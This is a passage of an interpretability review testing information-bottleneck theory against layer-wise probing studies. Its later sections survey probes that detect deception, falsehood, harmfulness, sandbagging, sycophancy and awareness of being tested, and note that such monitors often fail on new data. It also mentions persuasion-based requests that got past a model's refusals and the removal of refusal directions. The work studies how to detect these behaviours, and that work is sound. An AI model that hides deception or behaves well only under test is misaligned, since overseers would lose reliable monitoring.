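Of the four, only the measurements by Conklin and colleagues cover both sides of the bottleneck's trade-off. A proper test of a single layer would need estimates of both sides for that layer, with a context long enough to include what the layer depends on. Repeating the test with random weights, as in the image networks, would show how much of the result is due to training.

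Even a reliable measure of total compression would be little help in judging how much a layer retains about a single property S. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that probes could identify the speaker from the top layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, although speaker identity accounted for very little of those layers' variation. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent coordinates with variance 1, and a harmfulness label shifts one of them up or down by 2. A linear probe would be right 97.7% of the time, but the label would account for only 0.4% of the layer's variance. Removing the shift would change the entropy of the variance's distribution across coordinates only from 9.960 bits to 9.966.

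## Do layers drop what the task does not need?

Since total compression reveals little about any single property, a better test is to choose a property the task doesn't need and look for it directly. The bottleneck theory predicts that an optimal layer T holds no information about a property S that is independent of the predictions M about the target, because I(S;T) ≤ I(S;M).

### A yes-or-no question about an image

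In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple tested this on three models that answer questions about images: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They gave each model an image and a question, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere, and told it to reply in one word. The reply takes one bit, far less information than the image contains.

One set of images, CLEVR, contains computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects that differ in shape, size, material and colour. The team asked about every object in 2,400 scenes and asked an equal number of questions about objects that weren't there. They also blurred the images or added noise, which often flipped the answer from yes to no. The other set, MSCOCO, contains ordinary photographs.

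Linear probes were then used to test whether facts about the image could be recovered from the numbers the model computed to produce the first word of its reply. Some probes read the residual stream at a single layer. Others read the final logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens. The smallest set of logits was the pair for "yes" and "no", and the largest had 15 for each of the model's 33 to 41 layers.

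The team also used the tuned lens, which is trained to convert each layer's vector into the last layer's format and then applies the output step. Tracking the values for "yes" and "no" across all L layers gives a trajectory of 2L numbers. The table shows the range across the three models. All columns are accuracies except the object count, where lower is better.

| The probe reads | Type of noise | Target's colour | Target's size | Error in count of background objects | Person in photograph |
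|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Best single layer | 1.00 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Trajectory of "yes" and "no" | 0.95–1.00 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.73–0.81 | 1.13–1.32 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Two final logits | 0.37–0.51 | 0.14 | 0.55–0.56 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| Top 2L final logits | 0.97–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.72–0.81 | 1.17–1.27 | 0.73–0.84 |
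| Top 10L to 15L final logits | 1.00 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.90–0.92 |

Probes also identified the target's shape perfectly from the best layer, but every question names the shape, so this isn't evidence that the models keep information they don't need. Most questions also name another attribute, so Fedzechkina and colleagues split the scores by whether the question mentioned the attribute being probed. Mentioned attributes were easier to identify from the final logits, but probes using about L/2 logits also identified unmentioned ones with high accuracy.

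The last two columns cover things no question mentioned, but a question can still contain clues about them. If it mentions a skateboard, the photograph probably has a person in it, and if it needs a long description to single out one object, the scene is probably crowded. A probe given only the question would show how much these clues matter.

In the CLEVR scenes, residual-stream probes for the colours, sizes, materials and shapes of background objects scored between 0.56 and 0.87 at the best layer, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The paper's claim that probe scores on the residual stream are near ceiling for almost everything is therefore too strong for the background. The target's position on a three-by-three grid was also hard to read, with scores of 0.28 to 0.37 compared with 0.11 for guessing.

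### Where the loss happens

Very little of the loss happens between layers. The best layer was usually in the middle of the network, but the last layer typically did about as well on noise and on the target's attributes. The person result is consistent with this. The output step multiplies the last layer's normalised vector by a matrix, so the logits can't contain any information that the vector lacks. A few hundred logits were enough to score within three points of the best layer.

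Most of the loss comes from looking at only two logits. These two numbers determine the relative chances of "yes" and "no", so if Y is the yes-or-no answer, they contain the model's own version of M. A linear probe found no trace of the person in them. By the bound, an optimal layer should then contain almost nothing about the person, yet a probe on a single layer was right 93% to 94% of the time. (A linear probe could miss a nonlinear pattern in the two logits, but it would have to miss a lot to close that gap.)

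Noise is hard to decode from two logits, even though it changes the answer. The paper reports high accuracy for noise, but its tables show an accuracy of only 0.37 to 0.51 for the type of noise, not far above chance.

The trajectory and the top 2L final logits have the same number of values and reveal similar amounts of information. A small convolutional probe, which can use the order of the layers, detected the person from the trajectory with an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.75 for the linear probe. So part of the apparent loss of information in the trajectory was due to the linear probe.

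The final logits also matter for privacy, because some companies show their customers the top 20. Probes that used only those 20 still recovered many unmentioned attributes more often than chance.

This may not be a good test of the bottleneck, because the models were not trained only to answer yes or no about spheres. The question sets the task for one prompt, but training fitted the weights to a huge variety of text and images, and an encoder that is optimal for all of it may well keep the background. Older experiments on networks with a single fixed target avoid this problem.

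### Networks with one fixed target

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), Song and Shmatikov trained small networks to predict one label each, then tried to infer a different attribute from the last hidden layer. One network learned to classify faces by gender from photographs of 500 people and reached 98.8% accuracy. A second network used the 64 numbers in the first network's last hidden layer to identify the person in the photograph, and was right 33.7% of the time.

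Guessing would identify the right person 1.4% of the time. A gender label divides the people into two groups, so knowing it can at most double that accuracy, to 2.8%. If gender is nearly certain from each photograph, M contains little more than the label, and the layer holds far more information about identity than an optimal encoder would.

Other targets gave similar results. A network that predicted the age of a tweet's author also revealed which of 151 people had written it, with 38.5% accuracy against 6.9% for guessing. A network that classified scenes as indoor or outdoor revealed the exact type of scene with 31.0% accuracy, against 1.4% for guessing. But unlike the face networks, which were trained from scratch, the scene network's early layers came from a network already trained on ImageNet, so that earlier training could explain the result.

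Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same confound in language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentences, where tense can't help. A probe could still tell past from present on new sentences, with 82.8% accuracy for one model, compared with 82.9% for the same model trained on mixed tenses. Both scores fell to about 63% when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch instead of starting with pretrained ones.

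Taken alone, this result doesn't contradict the bottleneck, which only penalises information about things that vary in training. If every training sentence is in the past tense, tense has zero entropy, so a feature that detects it adds no bits to the encoding. The same goes for a gender classifier that Song and Shmatikov trained on faces of a single race. They could still use it to infer the race of new faces almost as well as they could with a classifier trained on several races.

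Ravichander and colleagues ran a fairer test with an artificial task. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. The presence of c, which is S here, varied throughout training and was irrelevant to the answer, so an optimal encoder would drop it. A probe could still detect it well above chance. Ordinary training therefore doesn't reliably remove irrelevant inputs, though they may fade, as in the linear network that Saxe and colleagues trained.

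### What is Y for a language model?

The best defence of the bottleneck is that a language model has no single answer to predict, so a detail that doesn't matter now may matter two paragraphs later. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a general-purpose model has to support targets that nobody knows in advance, which leaves open what Y should be.

The simplest choice is the next token. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes the objective this way, with the text so far as X. In his example, someone picks one of two coins, one that lands on A 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. To predict the next toss, an observer needs only the number of As minus the number of Bs. AAB, ABA and BAA all give a 68% chance of another A, so an optimal encoder encodes them identically, without their order. In this example,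 the difference is also enough to predict all later tosses.

An encoder that is optimal for predicting the next token often isn't optimal for predicting the whole continuation. Suppose a source repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. An encoder that is optimal for the next token would therefore merge the two cases. But the first bit is needed to predict the third, so an encoder that is optimal for the whole continuation may keep it.

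Y could also be the reward in later training, when developers score a model's replies. M would then be the expected reward for each possible reply. Whether a request is harmful might only slightly affect which words usually follow it on the web, but it could determine whether a helpful reply is rewarded or penalized. With this Y, the theory allows a model to keep information about harmfulness even where it barely helps predict ordinary text. Conklin and colleagues found more information about human preferences in Llama models after such training, though not consistently in Gemma.

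The wider the choice of Y, the less the theory rules out. A user might next ask about almost any property of an image. If Y is every possible continuation, M then determines S, and the bound allows a layer to keep all of S. The theory still predicts the order in which properties become worth keeping as β increases. Suppose S is a fair bit, and users later ask about it in one conversation in a thousand. Keeping S takes one bit and adds 0.001 bits about Y, so it is worthwhile only when β is above 1,000. If users ask about S in one conversation in ten, β needs to be above only 10.

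That prediction could be tested if someone fixed Y in advance, measured how often the text depends on each property, and had an independent estimate of β for each layer. Otherwise the theory is untestable, because a defender can explain any retained property by a possible later question and any lost one by a low β.

### Does the future explain what layers keep?

Some evidence suggests that layers keep information about the whole continuation, not just the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on artificial sources, including the three-bit pattern above. After each sequence, they computed the belief state, the probabilities that a perfect observer would assign to the source's hidden states. The belief state contains all the information in the sequence that helps predict what follows.

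The three-bit pattern has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A linear map from the residual stream recovered the belief states. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept distinctions that it needed only for predicting later tokens.

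Shai and colleagues explain why next-token training can produce this. The training loss covers every position, so a distinction that doesn't help predict the next token can still lower the loss at later positions. A recurrent network has to carry all such distinctions in its current state, while a transformer only has to represent them somewhere across its layers.

That is roughly where they found it. No single layer, including the last, represented the belief states well, but all the layers together did. For a simpler source, where different belief states also give different next-token probabilities, the last layer represented them accurately. This pattern fits a version of the bottleneck in which earlier layers keep information for predicting the continuation and the last layer keeps information for predicting the next token. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) similarly reports that transformers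 trained on constrained random walks computed a summary of the past in one stage and turned it into predictions in another.

Later work extends the finding to larger models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave six language models sequences from hidden-state sources in their prompts. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Shuffling the belief states reduced this to almost nothing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state variable in more realistic text and found that a model's residual stream contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs about the variable.

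These experiments show that models keep the information needed to predict the future, but the bottleneck also requires them to drop the rest. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should have the same possible futures, so an optimal encoder would merge them.

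A transformer with ordinary next-token training continued such pairs identically in only 65% of cases, although its next turn was always legal. Adding an objective that makes each hidden state predictable from the previous state and the next token raised the figure to 71% and cut the effective number of dimensions in the hidden states from 160 to 53. But fewer dimensions don't guarantee that histories merge. With another training method, the hidden states had only 58 effective dimensions, but the continuations were identical in only 64% of cases.

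Teoh and colleagues attribute this to attention. A later position can attend to any earlier token, so the model doesn't need to compress the past into a summary at each step. This also weakens the defence for the image models. If the user next asks about the background, the model can attend to the image again, so the vector behind the first "yes" doesn't have to contain that information.

The defence is even harder to apply to the last layer. In a standard transformer, later positions attend only to earlier positions' vectors from layers below the last. The last layer's vector is used only in the output step, so it can affect later text only through the token the model chooses. Yet the final logits show that this vector still contains information about whether there is a person in the photograph.

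If nearly all the probability for the next token falls on "yes" and "no", the background's effect on the probabilities of unlikely words adds almost nothing to I(Y;T). This holds even though the next token has a huge number of possible values and the background may slightly change the right probabilities for the unlikely ones. An optimal encoder would keep those small differences only at a very large β.

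The last token's final vector doesn't contain everything a later reader might need, either. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* trained decoders to rebuild 512-token passages from that vector. For a transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% for an untrained transformer. The same kind of transformer reached 33.5% when trained to reproduce its input. Next-token training therefore left usable capacity unfilled, but because the untrained transformer scored no higher, the result gives no sign that training removed much. A one-bit property of the passage can also still be readable from the vector when the decoder can't rebuild the whole passage.

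### Other reasons to keep information

Transformers may keep information because of their residual connections. Each layer adds its output f(h) to the old vector h, so a property in h stays unless f(h) cancels it. If f(h) and f(h′) differ by less than h and h′ do for any two different vectors h and h′, the layer can never map both to the same vector. Fedzechkina and colleagues mention residual connections as a likely cause but don't test them. Residual connections can't be the only cause, since the face classifiers that Song and Shmatikov trained had none.

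Spare width is a second cause, which Ravichander and colleagues tested directly by repeating their letter task with networks of 10 to 600 hidden units. Accuracy on the task stayed the same, but a probe had more trouble finding the irrelevant c in narrower networks. A network with room for a useless detail seems more likely to keep it, and a language model's layers have thousands of numbers per token.

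Then there is the training loss, which has no term that rewards forgetting. Song and Shmatikov tried adding one. Their modified objective penalised both I(X;T) and I(S;T):

| Trained to predict | Property S | Guessing | No penalty | With penalty | Target accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 10.6% | 1.1 points |
| Gender of a face (other photographs) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 2.2 points |
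| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 2.3% | 1.6 points |
| Patient's mortality risk | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 26.6% | 1.7 points |

For scenes, the penalty removed nearly all information beyond what the indoor-or-outdoor label could reveal. For faces, much of this information remained, and an attacker who first learned to undo the censoring raised the identification rate from 10.6% to 16.4%. Increasing the weight on I(X;T) lowered these scores further, but it could also stop the network from learning its task. Increasing the weight on I(S;T) did not lower the scores further on three of the datasets.

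Song and Shmatikov conclude that some of this retention may be unavoidable, because the features that reveal a person's gender also help to identify the person. They found that the early layers of networks trained for gender and for identity learned very similar features. Their explanation is plausible for faces, but the scene results suggest that the missing penalty explains most of the retention in other cases. The penalised networks also had noise in their representations, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty.

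Predicting future text can't explain these fixed-label results, because the networks had no future text to predict. The results show that width and the lack of a penalty are enough to preserve an irrelevant property, but not how much of a language model's retention has the same causes. Researchers could test this by training two language models on the same text, except that one model's copy never mentions some property S again after it first appears. If probes found S equally well in both models, later usefulness would not be the reason they kept it. The closest existing evidence comes from the taxi routes, where the transformer often distinguished histories that allowed the same future turns.

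## Where in the network can harmfulness, falsehood and deception be read?

In most published curves, probe scores for safety-relevant properties start low, level off somewhere in the middle of the network and fall slightly near the end. If each layer only compressed the one before, scores would instead be highest near the input and get steadily worse. But the best layer, and sometimes the whole result, can change with the test examples, so a curve can't be compared with a theory until it is clear what the probe detects.

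Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines it as the probability that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 means every example with the property scores higher than every example without it, and 0 means every one scores lower. Suppose a probe gives two lies scores of 3 and 7, and two honest answers scores of 1 and 5. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

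AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing layers, but a monitor has to pick one. *AgentDecept* (2026) used layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash to look for falsified results in records of a Gemini model's work as an agent. The AUROC was 0.979. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. (Since one model was reading another's text, the probe detected signs of falsification in the text, not an intention to deceive on GLM's part.)

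### Deception

Bajwa and Poesio gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model, 306 true facts, each after two different system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words of each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and probed the activations on the remaining words. These words are identical in both versions, so any difference between the activations must come from the system prompt. In cross-validation, a probe based on the difference between the average activations for the two prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1 at layers 12 and 13.

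The design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. Bajwa and Poesio report that their probe scored 0.964 on a separate set of scenarios where a character has a reason to lie.

The choice of layer 22 depends on the data used to select it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) retrained a probe of this kind on the same model. On held-out examples from its training set, the probe reached its maximum performance as early as layer 4. Layer 22 performed best only on a different set of role-play examples. At layer 4, the probe may detect little more than the word "dishonest" in the instructions, which attention can copy to later positions.

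Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a clearer rise in probe accuracy across layers. They had six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained a probe on the last token of each argument. Accuracy was near 50% in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% in models under 3 billion parameters and about 90% in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They concede that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be real deception.

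### Falsehood

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first looked for the hidden states that affect a model's answer. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced one state at a time with the matching state from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer shifted when they replaced states at the city's name, the end of the sentence, or the position where the model gives its answer. They suspected that the states at the end of the sentence held its truth value, and studied the state at the full stop in layer 15. The states for true and false statements began to separate in the early-middle layers, and later for statements that joined two facts with "and".

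In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC close to 0 on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". These probes probably detected whether the city and the country belong together, which they do in true affirmative sentences but not in true negated ones. By the middle layers, a single direction worked for both kinds of sentence.

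Harder statements became readable in later layers. For sums with one operation, the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12. For statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, it reached 0.82 at layer 25, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these statements. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

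Studies of hallucination concern whether the model's own output is true. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the best layers for detection were between 16 and 20 in two models. Detection declined only slightly after that. In Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell from 0.867 at layer 20 to 0.848 at layer 26.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe that separates refused harmful requests from accepted harmless ones could be detecting either harmfulness or the coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the few fixed tokens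 that end the user's turn, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Harmfulness is therefore easier to read at the end of the instruction, and the decision to accept or refuse is easier to read at the end of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28.

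*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model whose output comes from layer 18. Refused and answered requests differed most along the harmfulness direction at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this gives an AUROC of about 0.75. The change that accompanied refusal grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. Some of that growth is expected, because residual-stream vectors generally get longer with depth.

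Harmfulness can be much easier to read than the difference between refused and answered requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a gap of 5.01 standard deviations between harmful and harmless instructions in GPT-OSS, which would give an AUROC above 0.999. A monitor can use the harmfulness signal even when the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal in Qwen2. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

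### Awareness of being tested

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes to detect this distinction, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers. It then tested the best probe for each dataset on other data and compared it with random directions.

Such checks are important because the best of many layers can score well by luck. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the best layer for many open models, with AUROCs mostly between 0.67 and 0.81. The average over all layers was usually close to 0.5, and the best layers were scattered. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the peak was at layer 46 before instruction training and at layer 16 after it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight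 Language Models* (2026) finds some order in the peaks, whose relative depth changed with model size across 11 models. But such weak scores make evaluation awareness a poor test of any theory of depth.

The latest results are no stronger. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to detect when a model is aware of being evaluated but doesn't say so. The best probe, applied at the position just before the model began to reason, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions from earlier work had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, although one reached 0.931 on a single benchmark.

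Several of these studies used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so their layers can be compared directly:

| Property | Source | Best layer of 32 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple facts | Poulis and colleagues | From 4 | Close to 1 |
| Instruction to deceive | Bajwa and Poesio | 12 | 1.000 |
| Being tested | *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* | 12 | 0.718 |
| Hallucination while reasoning | *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | 16 | 0.880 |
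| Agreeing with a user's false claim | Bajwa and Poesio | 19 | 0.940 |
| High-stakes situation | Bajwa and Poesio | 20 | 0.949 |

### What else could a probe be detecting?

These scores often fall sharply on new data. The best of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes dropped from 1.000 to 0.706 on the role-play scenarios where the larger model had reached 0.964. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it detected 7.8% of the deceptive answers. The best probe still scored 0.992 on another new set, which kept the design of the training data by changing only the system prompt.

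A layer can contain information about deception that a probe trained on a different kind of deception fails to detect. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on the two that involved insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained directly on each kind scored between 0.87 and 0.95, using only 100 dimensions taken from the role-play data.

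The layer therefore contained a better direction than the one the original probe had learned. Yoo and Skapars searched for the dimensions that transferred best, and a probe trained on role-play came close to these higher scores with 8 to 15 of them. The search used labels from the new data, so it shows what is possible but isn't a method for finding unknown kinds of deception.

von Klinski and colleagues identified some of the things that probes detect instead. They had Llama-3.3-70B play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes could tell the character's false answers from a normal assistant's true ones, but so could anyone who had seen the system prompt. When both answers followed the same flat-earther prompt, the score of the Goldowsky-Dill probe discussed above fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from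 0.901 to 0.328.

Part of the reason was that the probes were tracking obedience. In a further test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. Nearly every existing probe scored far below chance, so these probes were ranking obedient answers as true. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with added examples in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly, and this probe scored 0.976 on the flat-earther type of test. Other confounders probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for confounders but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

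Probes for harmfulness can rely on a request's wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and a classifier that only counts words and short phrases came fairly close to the probes' accuracy. They then rewrote harmful requests to be harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified only 20.6% of one such set as harmless. When they also changed the phrasing, it classified 96.0% correctly.

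The study also compared layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on familiar data was 97.9% at the first layer and 99.5% at the last, but on a new set of harmful requests it was 23.3% at the first and 41.7% at the last. Accuracy that stays near 100% across layers can therefore come from wording that is available in the earliest layers, so it is weak evidence of where the model represents harmfulness.

The drop may be less serious than it looks, because the new set contained only harmful requests and 41.7% is the share of them that scored above a threshold chosen on other data. If all the new scores had shifted down, harmful requests could still rank above harmless ones. Von Klinski and colleagues got much better results just by changing the training examples, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B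 directly whether the same requests were harmful, it classified 99.8% of them correctly.

Even a better probe may need examples of each kind of falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds but scored about 0.55 on answers the model had changed to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, including those answers. So a common direction exists, but a researcher without examples of sycophancy may not find it.

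### Do the best layers for reading and steering agree?

A direction can be readable without affecting what the model does. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that adding the refusal direction to the residual stream made models refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affects how it replies to the request.

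The effect of removing a direction depends on the layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests from Gemma-2-9B. This had almost no effect on refusals at layer 9, but a clear effect at layers 20 and 31. At layer 31, the wording of the remaining refusals also changed, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings about the danger.

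Bajwa and Poesio compared reading with steering. They added each direction at blocks of five layers and measured how far the model's yes-or-no judgement of a conversation moved. Steering for deception worked best at layers 11 to 15, which include layer 12, the best layer for reading. For sycophancy and high stakes, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, about ten layers before the best layers for reading. One possible reason is that a change must be made early enough for later layers to act on it, while a probe works better after those layers have processed the conversation.

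When Bajwa and Poesio steered the model on new data, its replies mostly stayed the same, even where its judgement changed a lot. The main exception was sycophancy at one setting, where the average rating rose from about 1 to above 9 out of 10, but the coherence of the replies fell by more than half.

Timing also can't explain every failure. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 of the multilingual model, and the resulting increase in the probability of a refusal faded within about two layers. Zhao and colleagues did get refusals by steering other models with a harmfulness direction, so the link between that direction and refusal seems to differ between models.

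Ying and colleagues found that truth directions specific to one kind of statement steered the model towards correct answers, while the general truth direction made its answers slightly worse. So the best direction for monitoring may be a poor one for intervention. Evaluation awareness shows a similar gap. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports peak AUROCs above 0.70 in six models for probes that distinguish test prompts from other prompts. But the probe's score gave less than 0.06 bits of information about a judge's rating of how strongly the model's response expressed evaluation awareness.

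### A steady fall with depth

If β falls from layer to layer, as Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed, information about S should decrease or stay the same. The information that linear probes can read often increases instead. Probe accuracy for deception rose from chance to a peak two-thirds of the way through the models that Boxo and colleagues tested, and probes could read truth in arithmetic only in later layers. These increases don't rule out a fall in Shannon information.

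The small decline near the output is in the predicted direction. But late layers also prepare the next token, and *Streaming Hallucination Detection* suggests that this dilutes the truth signal. A stronger probe could help distinguish the two explanations. If it matched the score from earlier layers when applied to a late layer, the information would still be there in a form that is harder to read.

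The layers also share much of what probes can read. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether an answer would be true by averaging probe scores across layers. This beat the other methods they compared in 23 of 24 tests. Weighting the layers differently added little, because the differences between layers largely repeated what the average already captured. Successive refinement would produce this overlap, since each finer description contains the coarser one. But residual connections also carry earlier content forward, so overlap alone can't show that the descriptions are optimal.

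### Survival in proportion to the effect on the output

In the two-bit example, an optimal encoder dropped the property that added little information about the target long before it dropped the one that added a lot. If layers worked this way, the properties that matter most for the output should last the longest.

The results on refusal loosely fit a compression account. In the multilingual model, the signal related to harmfulness peaked in the middle of the network, while the change that produces the refusal was largest at the end. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the prompt, requests group by whether the model will refuse them rather than by whether they are harmful. But any network that computes its decision from earlier evidence would show the same pattern, whether or not it compresses.

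Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, support an assumption behind the prediction. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Knowing whether earlier statements were true then helps to predict later ones, and the model learned a direction that separated true statements from false ones. This suggests that a model can come to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. A one-layer model can't show how far this information persists through a deeper network.

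The general truth direction seems to count against the prediction, since it is easy to read but doesn't steer the model towards correct answers. This is weak evidence, because the model may use another copy of the same information. When Boxo and colleagues removed deception directions one at a time, it took nearly 100 rounds in their largest model before a new probe did no better than chance. Steering also measures how a model responds to an artificial change, while the theory concerns how many bits S adds about the target for each bit needed to record S. None of these studies measured that ratio for several properties and compared it with the depth at which each one fades, so we can't tell from existing data whether survival follows the ratio.

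### Sudden loss at particular depths

If deeper layers correspond to lower values of β, a network would go through the bifurcations in reverse, merging inputs that earlier layers had kept distinct. A property could then disappear from the representation over one or two layers while others remained.

No study here reports a sudden loss. The sharpest changes are gains or rearrangements, such as the turn in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B after which the truth probe works on negated sentences. Declines in the later layers are gradual. The Gemma ablation results can't show whether a change is sudden or gradual, because the layers tested (9, 20 and 31) are too far apart.

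A sudden drop in separation might also barely change AUROC. If the gap between two bell-shaped groups of scores shrank by a third, from six standard deviations to four, AUROC would fall only from 0.99999 to 0.998. Bajwa and Poesio's deception curve is in that range from layer 11 to layer 20. Nothing so far supports bifurcations in depth, but the data can't rule them out. A better test would be to plot the probe's loss in bits, or the gap itself, at every layer and check whether several probes jump at the same depth.

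### Properties computed in stages

A simpler explanation for most of these curves is that a model computes a property in steps, and a probe can read it once the last step is done. To judge "The city of Paris is not in Australia", a model can first retrieve where Paris is and then apply the "not". That would explain why probes label negated sentences backwards in earlier layers and correctly in later ones. Sums and counting need more intermediate results and become readable later.

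Bajwa and Poesio explain their best layers in the same way. Their deception probe only has to detect which system prompt the model received, while their sycophancy probe has to combine the reply with whether the user's claim was true, because the training data also include cases where the user was right and agreement was honest. The order of the best layers fits this explanation, but there are only three properties to compare, and the datasets differ in length and format as well as difficulty.

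Researchers could test both staged computation and the bottleneck by training two models on the same tasks and making a property such as sycophancy matter for later text in only one of them. If the layer where the property becomes readable depends on the steps needed to compute it, as staged computation predicts, that layer should be about the same in both models. If the bottleneck also applies, the property should then fade at an earlier layer in the model where it doesn't matter for later text.
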